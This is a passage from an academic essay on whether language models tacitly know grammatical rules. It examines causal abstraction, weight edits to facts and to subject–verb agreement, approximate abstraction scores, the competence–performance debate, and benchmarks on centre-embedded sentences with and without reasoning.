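Wright also questions why the axioms themselves should mirror the causes. Someone who accepts the evidence about causes could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single physical state helps explain all the sentences containing *a*. Alexander Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Davies's requirement that the axioms mirror the causes, and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it. Keeping a list is also impossible for a grammar with infinitely many sentences, since they can't all be listed. Still, Wright's combination of a theory of the language with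 a separate hypothesis about causes is close to what causal abstraction requires, since a grammar always needs a supplement before anyone can test it.

### When rules and states do not match one to one

Even with Davies's condition, a syntactic rule may not have a single content for one state to carry. The rule S → NP[n] VP[n] allows a sentence to consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, puts them in that order, and makes their numbers match. A network could store these separately, and damage to the part for agreement could then produce "the keys rusts" while leaving the word order intact. Pullum's kind of grammar suits the proposal better here, because agreement is a separate statement in it.

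One state might also implement several rules. Four of the five rules contain the letter n, and together they pass number from the noun to the verb. If attention carries the number of "keys" straight to the position where the model predicts the verb, one component does what all four rules do. Agreement would be causally systematic in such a network, but the four rules would not exist as separate states.

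Conversely, a transformer could build exactly the tree that the grammar assigns and still have two lasting states for one rule. "The keys to the cabinets to the key" uses the rule NP[n] → D N[n] PP twice, with one use inside the other. If the transformer builds the inner phrase in one layer and the outer phrase in a later one, it uses different weights each time it applies the rule.

Wright sees no reason to expect a one-to-one match between rules and states. He compares a theory of meaning to a program that explains how pigeons find their way home. A theorist can work out what information the program must contain before anyone knows how the bird embodies it, and a piece of that information need not have its own state. This is sensible, but if any rule may correspond to any collection of weights, investigators learn little from failing to find the rule in one place. They should at least decide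 in advance which sentences a change to the chosen weights should affect.

### Rules as mechanisms

A rule stays the same from input to input, so it is more like a mechanism than the value of a variable. In a network, it would belong to the weights rather than the activations. If the subject's number H influences the verb's number V, the agreement rule is the function in V := H, and the plural in "the keys" is an input to that function.

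To test a rule directly, an investigator has to change a mechanism. The 2025 theory of Geiger and colleagues allows for this with three kinds of intervention:

- A hard intervention fixes a value, as in V := singular.
- A soft intervention substitutes another function, as in V := the opposite of H.
- An interventional takes the existing mechanism and turns it into a new one, as in V := the opposite of whatever the old mechanism gives.

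The soft intervention and the interventional differ when the network is imperfect. Suppose its old mechanism sometimes makes the verb agree with an attractor, as in "the key to the cabinets rust". The soft intervention would make the verb depend on the subject alone, removing the attractor's influence. The interventional would keep that influence and reverse the result. Replacing a vector's value along one learned direction, as researchers have done to study agreement, is also an interventional, because the old mechanism still determines everything outside that direction.

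The condition for causal abstraction applies unchanged to these cases. The intervention on the network can be a change to its weights, and the matching intervention on the high-level model can be a change to the rule.

One could also treat the rule as a variable, R, and write V := R(H). But an interchange intervention within one network cannot change R, because R has the same value for the base and the source. Changing R would require a different network as the source. For example, one could train a copy of the network until it reverses agreement, then move the copy's weights into the original a few at a time to see which ones produce the reversal.

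Changing the number of a subject and changing the agreement rule have different effects, even where the next verb is the same:

| Change | "The keys behind the cabinet …" | "The keys behind the cabinet lost … shine" | Verbs in other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make this subject singular | "rusts" | "its" | No change |
| Reverse the agreement rule | "rusts" | "their" | Reversed |

Swapping activations makes the first kind of change, so it tests the products of the rule. It tests the rule itself only indirectly, by showing that verbs respond to the subject's number as the rule requires. In a network with ten verbs and a separate mechanism for each, every swap would succeed, because each mechanism copies the subject's number correctly. The results would not distinguish this network from one with a single mechanism for all ten verbs, which is the distinction Evans cared about.

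### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies himself denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. According to Budding, he required two things besides causal systematicity. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, which is easy to grant for words. Inputs that call for the same treatment must also share some physical property that makes the system treat them alike. Davies called this second requirement syntactic structure, although it isn't specific to grammar.

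A symbolic computer program easily meets this requirement, because a symbol is the same wherever it occurs. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Davies argued that if the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that one component processes both.

Budding replies that the requirement is too strict, and that a network only needs to place similar inputs close together. A language model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, and the model tends to process nearby vectors similarly.

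A standard transformer starts from the same vector for "coffee" in every context, apart from any information about position, so all occurrences of a word share a property at the input. A shared property is harder to find in later layers, where the vectors take in context, and for categories such as "plural noun", whose members have no token in common.

Closeness is also the wrong property for grammar, because agreement requires all plural nouns to share something that singular nouns lack. "Key" and "keys" are close in meaning but need different verb forms, while "keys" and "farmers" are far apart in meaning but need the same one. A direction in activation space can supply the shared property if plural nouns lie towards one end and singular nouns towards the other, whatever else their vectors contain. The interventions on agreement described earlier revealed such directions. They answer Davies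 better than closeness does, and stay nearer to his original requirement.

### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence for causal systematicity is about how language models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them one part at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined information across positions.

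Meng and colleagues treated such a part as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key in this case is the vector at the last token of the subject, "Tower", and the value contains what the model associates with the Eiffel Tower. They then changed the weights so that the same key returned a new value. If W is the matrix of weights, k the key and v the new value, the simplest edit that does this is

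W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k).

The new matrix maps k exactly to v. It maps any other vector x to the old result plus (k·x)/(k·k) times the change made for k, so side effects depend on how much x overlaps with k. Meng and colleagues used a more refined version.

After one such edit, which made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when asked about walking to the tower. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited part is a causal common factor, since an edit to one memorised sentence would have changed only that sentence.

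Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the place the tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the network stored the fact where the investigator made the change. The same is true of rules. An investigator could reverse agreement for all verbs by adding a step just before the output that swaps "rust" with "rusts", "know" with "knows" and so on, without changing the mechanism that had chosen between them.

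Experiments that edit facts also provide weaker evidence about grammar than they might seem to. The location of the Eiffel Tower is attached to a name, much as one of Evans's axioms is attached to a word, and the edit uses that name as its key. No name or noun could be the key to the agreement rule. According to Budding, there is fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules, but the editing experiments in the argument are about facts. Few experiments have edited the weights behind one grammatical rule and measured the effect across many words, so Evans's criterion has been tested on grammar much less than the number of agreement studies might suggest.

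### Editing the agreement rule

The same kind of edit could change a rule if its key were a direction shared by all nouns. Let a be a direction of length 1 along which plural nouns have positive values and singular nouns have negative values of the same size. Let W now be a matrix through which attention reads the noun's vector x on the way to predicting the verb. The edit

W′ = W − 2(Wa)aᵀ

gives W′x = Wx − 2(a·x)Wa. This is what the old matrix would have given for a noun of the opposite number, with everything else about the noun unchanged. Like the edit for the Eiffel Tower, it adds a single product of two vectors to the matrix. It affects far more sentences only because far more words have a component along a.

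If this part of the network mediates agreement for all verbs, the edited model should prefer "the keys to the cabinet rusts" and "the farmers near the clerk knows". It should make the same error with nouns and verbs that the investigator did not use to find a. It should still write "these keys" and "their shine", which depend on other rules. Other parts of the network read the noun's vector through their own matrices, so the edit does not directly affect them. This is an advantage over changing the vector, which would alter the noun's number for every later part that reads it.

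If a network has several components for agreement, editing one of them might barely change the network's behavior. The investigator would then have to edit them together, but an edit that covers enough of the network could produce almost any result. A useful control is to make edits of the same size elsewhere and compare the damage to other patterns, such as word order and the choice of determiner.

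Fine-tuning, which means training a trained network a little further on new examples, is closer to Davies's test of revision. One could train a model on ten verbs with reversed agreement and see whether a hundred others reverse too. If they do, a common factor may be responsible. But training can also create a common factor that wasn't there before. A model with a separate mechanism for each verb might learn a general step that swaps verb endings at the output, because that is the easiest way to reproduce the new examples. To make that explanation less likely, one could let training change only the component that ablation has identified, and compare the result with the same amount of training elsewhere in the network.

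These methods could distinguish grammars that the tests considered so far cannot. The five-rule grammar has one rule for S, while the ten-rule version without shared letters has a singular rule and a plural rule. If each rule has its own state, a network with the ten-rule grammar could lose plural agreement and keep singular agreement, or the reverse. In a network with the five-rule grammar, both should fail together. The investigator would need to find damage that removes each kind of agreement alone, because a network that has lost all information about number may use the singular everywhere and so appear to have kept the singular rule.

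If, as Chomsky holds, a grammar describes knowledge used in both speaking and understanding, the same rule should also serve both. In "The sheep are behind the cabinet, and the porter wants to sell …", only the verb shows that there are several sheep, so the next word should be "them". If "are" were replaced with "is", the next word should be "it". Suppose that reversing a component of the model makes it write "the keys rusts". If the same reversal also makes the model continue the sentence containing "are" with "it", then one lasting state underlies both choosing a verb and inferring the noun's number from a verb. If only the choice of verb changes, the network has learned agreement at least twice, and no single part of it corresponds to the grammar's one rule.

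## Whether a network that makes mistakes can still realise the grammar

A grammar is an exact causal abstraction of a network only if every intervention gives the result the grammar predicts. A competence grammar does not describe lapses, so if the network has any, the exact test will reject even a grammar that is right about the network's rules. But an investigator who simply tolerates mismatches may accept a grammar that the network does not follow.

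### Scoring an imperfect match

According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), perfect abstraction is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers need a graded measure. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the general form of such a measure, known as approximate abstraction. The score is

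S [ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P.

Sim measures how similar the translated state of the network is to the state of the high-level model. P is a distribution over the interventions i. S is a statistic, such as the average, that combines these similarity scores.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, as Geiger and colleagues explain. Its similarity measure is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and its statistic is the average. Because it compares only outputs, it ignores mismatches in the intermediate variables. An investigator could compare those variables too, or report the worst result instead of the average. But if each result can only be 0 or 1, reporting the worst amounts to the exact test again, because a single failure makes it 0.

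The choice of distribution matters just as much, because one high-level intervention usually corresponds to many low-level ones. In a climate example from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), many detailed wind maps amount to the same overall wind, so the comparison needs a distribution over the maps. Similarly, many activation patterns correspond to a plural subject. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways of sampling. One can draw a high-level intervention and then a matching low-level one, or draw low-level interventions directly.

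The two ways of drawing activations can give quite different scores. Suppose swaps always work when they make the subject singular and work half the time when they make it plural. If nine out of ten subjects in the text are singular, drawing activations from the text gives a score of 95%. Drawing "singular" and "plural" equally often gives 75%. Any score also depends on how deeply the investigator nests the test sentences, because the toy grammar has no longest sentence.

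A high-level model can score imperfectly even when the network makes no mistakes. Pîslar and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and compared its layers with several high-level models. Up to the fourth layer, the network still held the three numbers separately. By the eleventh, only the model that adds all three at once fitted. Between those layers, every model that computes an intermediate result, such as the sum of the first two numbers, was only partly accurate. The model that adds all three at once was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it computes no intermediate result that could fail to match the network.

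Pîslar and colleagues respond by combining models, so that different inputs fall under different simple models and some inputs fall under none. They find that covering more inputs with structured models lowers accuracy. With this method, an investigator could limit the claim that the network realises the grammar to sentences with little nesting, which might raise the score considerably. The combined model would then show where the grammar fits but not why it fails elsewhere.

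### A machine with a shortened stack

Chomsky and Miller's machine fails because it has only a small memory for unfinished phrases. Berwick and Weinberg describe it as a pushdown automaton with a truncated stack. A pushdown automaton reads a sentence from left to right and stores information in a stack, where it can add or remove only the top item.

To see how it works, suppose that the toy grammar also has relative clauses:

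```
NP[n] → D N[n] RC
RC    → that NP[m] VT[m]
```

RC stands for relative clause, and VT for a verb that takes an object, such as "see" or "drops". These rules permit "the keys that the guest that the porters see drops rust". Linguists call this centre-embedding, because each relative clause is in the middle of another clause. The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects, so a stack is well suited to matching them.

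In a simplified version, the machine adds each subject's grammatical number to the stack. At each verb, it removes the top number and requires the verb to match. A limited version of this machine has room for only two numbers on its stack, so adding a third pushes out the oldest. If the stack is empty when it reaches a verb, it uses the singular.

| After reading | Full stack (top at the right) | Stack with two places |
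|---|---|---|
| the keys | plural | plural |
| that the guest | plural, singular | plural, singular |
| that the porters | plural, singular, plural | singular, plural |
| see | plural, singular | singular |
| drops | plural | empty |
| Next verb | "rust" | "rusts" |

The shortened machine gets two verbs right and the third wrong, although it contains the same rules as the full one. Berwick and Weinberg say that such a machine "knows" the language but cannot make full use of the rules.

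People make a similar mistake. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) describes an experiment by Gibson and Thomas in which people read "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack". This sentence lacks a verb for the nurse, but people found it as acceptable as the complete version, which has "admitted" before "met". The shortened machine would accept it too, because it stores only two of the three subjects and the sentence has two verbs.

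A second machine forgets nothing but follows a different rule, which makes a verb singular if two other subjects came between it and its own subject. On sentences with up to three nested subjects, it makes the same mistakes as the shortened machine. If one test in five uses three nested subjects, and the first noun is plural in half of these, the original grammar scores 90% against both machines. Swapping the number of the first noun cannot distinguish the machines, because in both of them the swap has no effect on the last verb of the longest sentences. The score measures how often a system departs from the grammar, whether the system has lost a noun's number or follows a different rule.

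An early attempt to measure competence by intervention has the same limitation. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, introduce a framework called CALM. It defines a language model's competence at a task as

the average of S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ).

M is the language model, G is a causal model of the task, and x is an input. The expression do(z) means setting properties of the input, such as the subject's number, to the values z inside the model. S is the similarity of the two outputs, from 0 to 1. In subject-verb agreement, changing the subject's number should change the verb, but adding a phrase such as "a genus of apes" after the subject should not.

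Davies, Jiang and Zhai applied CALM to BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 14 tasks about word meaning, such as filling the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". They altered the models' activations until a probe detected a different property, and measured how the predictions changed. They report that the results helped explain and predict the two models' behaviour across the tasks. CALM improves on plain accuracy, because a model that relies on accidental cues can be accurate without being competent in this sense. But a causal model of the task has no variable for the language model's memory, so a language model that had the right rule but sometimes failed to retain the subject would score as partly incompetent.

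### Adding memory to the high-level model

A high-level model that includes memory can separate the two machines. Let K be the number of places in the stack, M the numbers now in it, and V the number of the next verb. The mechanisms are:

- After a subject with number n, M becomes the last K items of the old M followed by n.
- At a verb, V is the last item of M, or singular if M is empty. M then loses that item.

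The mechanism for V contains the grammar's agreement rule, and K sets the memory limit. Raising K from 2 to 3 changes "rusts" to "rust" in the long sentence without changing the mechanism for V, and with K unlimited the model makes no mistakes. The machine with the different rule already stores the number of "keys", and more memory would not make it use that number. More memory should therefore remove the errors of a system that follows the grammar, but not those of a system with another rule.

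A trained network has no setting labelled K, but an investigator could instead restore the grammatical number that the network seems to have lost. The investigator would find a direction in the network's activations that encodes the subject's number in short sentences such as "the keys rust", then set it to plural just before the last verb of the long sentence. If the network then gives "rust" a higher probability than "rusts", the lost number may have been the problem. But the intervention may also have supplied the answer so late that the network no longer had to apply a rule.

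To test whether the restored number passes through the ordinary agreement rule, the investigator can reverse that rule with the kind of weight edit described earlier. If the number does pass through the rule, restoring "plural" in the edited network should produce "rusts". If it still produces "rust", the number has bypassed the rule. The investigator should also check that the restoration does not change verbs in other clauses.

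The stack may be the wrong kind of memory for a transformer, because attention can reach "keys" however many nouns come after it. A transformer is more likely to fail because it retrieves the wrong noun, or because it has too few layers to work out which noun belongs to which verb. The pattern of mistakes can help identify the limit. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) describes nested sentences in which both people and models make relatively more agreement errors on an inner verb, particularly when its subject is singular and the other two nouns are plural. A stack that loses its oldest item would fail on the outermost verb instead, so confusion between similar nouns fits these errors better.

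### A model that fits almost perfectly and one that copies the errors

Even a good memory model will leave some errors unexplained. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that compares two pairs of shapes and that a simple causal model, M, fits almost perfectly. The network wrongly treats a square followed by a pentagon as a matching pair when these are the second pair, so it gives the wrong answer for nine of the 81 inputs. A second model, M*, is identical to M except that its variable for the second pair has the same exception built in, and it fits the network perfectly. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, the network strictly speaking implements M*, not M.

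A competence grammar is in the same position as M. For any finite record of a network's agreement errors, someone can write a grammar that includes an exception for each error and so fits the record better than the competence grammar does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons why M might still be the better explanation. One is simplicity. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, gives a way to measure it, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

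|H| + |D : H|,

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D : H| is the length of the data D once H is given. Suppose that a grammar takes 200 bits to write down, and that each of 50 errors takes 10 bits to record. M then costs 200 bits for the grammar and 500 for the errors. M* includes the errors in the grammar, so it costs 700 bits for the hypothesis and nothing more. The totals are equal. If a memory limit that takes 30 bits to state accounts for all 50 errors, the grammar with that limit costs only 230 bits.

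On these figures, M is no simpler than a plain list of exceptions, but the grammar with memory is much simpler than both. This result also fits Katzir's view that a law is a part one can isolate within the best explanation, and may hold even when other factors obscure it on the surface.

Another reason is that, according to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a general practice of preferring simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. M* will predict new data less well than M if its exceptions were accidents of one test, for instance if the network makes a mistake after one preceding paragraph and not after another. If the same mistake recurs in every context, M* will predict better. M* and M make the same predictions on inputs outside M*'s list of exceptions, so results on those inputs cannot favour either. The memory model makes a riskier prediction, since it implies errors in deeply nested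 sentences that nobody has tested yet.

A further reason comes from the common requirement, which Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it. Under M, the network's state for the second pair means "these two match", which is wrong when the pair is a square and a pentagon. Under M*, the same state means "these two match, or they are a square and a pentagon", which is never wrong. Likewise, if a network treats the subject of "the key to the cabinets" as plural, we can say that it has misrepresented the subject's number only under the simpler grammar.

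An investigator can look for such a misrepresentation by checking other words that depend on the subject, such as "its" or "their". If only the verb is wrong, the network made the error after it had identified the subject correctly.

The objection to all these reasons is that they go beyond causal fit. Interventions show which results a network gives, and M* matches those results by construction, so calling one of them an error requires a standard from elsewhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the standard could come from a larger system that treats the response as an error and tends to correct it, so that the network moves towards M as an ideal. This works less well for a language model, because training moves it towards the text it learns from. If people write "the key to the cabinets are", training rewards the model for predicting that too.

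The objection holds for M and M*, but it applies less to a grammar with a memory variable. Such a grammar implies that one particular change will remove a whole class of errors, and M* does not. An investigator who can test this causal claim does not have to rely on simplicity alone.

### Katzir's argument

Katzir has argued since 2023, and in 2024 together with Danny Fox, that language models have no distinction between competence and performance. People often fail to understand a doubly nested sentence at first but succeed when they have more time. They also often correct an agreement error when they reread the sentence. The best explanation is that they had the right knowledge but could not apply it quickly enough. On Katzir's view, a language model's behaviour reflects its competence directly, so if it misreads a sentence, the error is in its knowledge.

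In 2023, Katzir illustrated the point with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When asked what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", the model answered that the sentence was nonsensical, and it gave the same answer when told to think a bit longer. In the lecture of January 2026, Katzir still held that there is no evidence of difficulty in language models and that "their errors are competence errors".

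If this is right, adding a memory variable to the high-level model is pointless, because no change to memory would remove the errors. The grammar would misdescribe the network wherever the two differ.

One reply is that telling a model to think longer does not by itself give it more time to compute. Like any transformer, GPT-3.5 could use extra time only by writing out intermediate steps, which it did not do. A better comparison with rereading would be to give a model the beginning of a sentence twice before it predicts the verb, because it can draw on the whole of the first copy when it processes the second.

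Worked examples can also help a model without changing its weights. Hardt asked GPT-4 questions such as "Who saw who?" about nested sentences. When the sentences had four relative clauses, GPT-4 answered 19.5% of the questions correctly without examples and 84.5% after seeing five. The examples may have taught it a trick, because the question was about the innermost clause and the answer was always the two nouns just before the verb. The improvement therefore may not mean that GPT-4 already had knowledge it was not using.

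Hardt therefore also asked about the next clause out, where the trick fails. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 relative clauses | 3 relative clauses | 4 relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 41.0 |
| 25 | 99.5 | 100 | 84.0 |
| 30 | 99.5 | 100 | 69.0 |

Some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format, because Hardt counted only exact matches as correct. A more complicated counting trick could also produce the correct answers, although GPT-4 reached 100% with three clauses after 15 examples when the length of the noun phrases varied. Hardt concludes that it is too early to speak of pure competence, but GPT-4 comes much closer to it than people do.

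Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses how the competence–performance distinction is used to dismiss language models, and argues that, given what they learn from text alone, we should carefully reassess their relevance to linguistics. For causal abstraction, the most important reply to Katzir is that the origin of an error is a causal question. A conversation with a model cannot show whether its rule is wrong or the rule received the wrong input. If we apply Katzir's own standard of explanation to a network's internal states, the better explanation could be a simple rule together with a separate source of error.

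### Centre-embedding with and without extra computation

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, so researchers can test directly whether more computation helps. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven difficult kinds of sentence. One kind was doubly nested, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" People answered 32.3% of these questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both scored 98% even at their lowest reasoning setting.

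The human figure measures how people perform under pressure, not what they can work out with the sentence in front of them. Participants saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer.

More reasoning could hardly improve a score of 98%. Its effect on smaller models was mixed:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Change with reasoning (percentage points) |
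|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 25 | +61 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 66 | +22 |
| Qwen-8B | 66 | +20 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 59 | +4 |
| Qwen-14B | 79 | −4 |
| Qwen-0.6B | 52 | −27 |

The large gains contradict the claim that extra time does not help a language model. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models do well on nested sentences because they have a larger working memory than people, but say this still needs testing. They contrast nested sentences with garden-path sentences, which strain memory less and on which reasoning helped less consistently.

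Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested much deeper nesting, with up to six relative clauses. Their dataset, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences. Half of the sentences are plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and half have the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six, depending on the model.

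Plausibility made little difference with one or two clauses, but with three or more the models did better on plausible sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the models stop using structure and rely on associations between meanings instead. A grammar with limited memory could produce the same pattern if the network relies on plausibility when it loses track of the structure. The two explanations predict different results when the memory limit is eased, and the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit the limited-memory explanation well. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on the easy questions, such as who did what to whom, about sentences with six clauses.

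| | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 80.9 | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| With reasoning | 94.6 | 91.9 | 2.7 |

Reasoning removed most of the errors and nearly all of the dependence on plausibility, although the weights stayed the same. The other models fit this pattern less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. In one chain of reasoning, Gemini chose a verb because it made sense, although the structure required a different one. On hard questions about chains of events, Claude rose from 15.6% to only 60.8% on implausible sentences with six clauses. Extra computation can also introduce errors. On medium-difficulty questions about implausible one-clause sentences, reasoning lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5%. Madhusudan and colleagues found that models sometimes count the people or things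 in a sentence correctly and then switch to a wrong answer as they continue reasoning.

The effect of plausibility did not grow steadily in people, but that comparison used only 24 volunteers and one sentence of each type at each depth.

These experiments test comprehension, so they do not show whether extra computation also corrects agreement. They also do not show that a model's quick answers and its reasoned answers depend on the same rules. A model that reasons can list the nouns and verbs and pair them in reverse order, even if it has no such rule for ordinary reading. To find out, an investigator could locate the part of the network that links verbs to their subjects in simple sentences, change it so that it makes a recognisable mistake, and let the model reason about deeply nested sentences. If the same mistake appears in the reasoned answers, the extra computation has let the network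 apply rules it already had to harder sentences. If the reasoned answers remain correct, the network has solved the sentences in another way, and its success is not evidence that its quick answers depended on the grammar.
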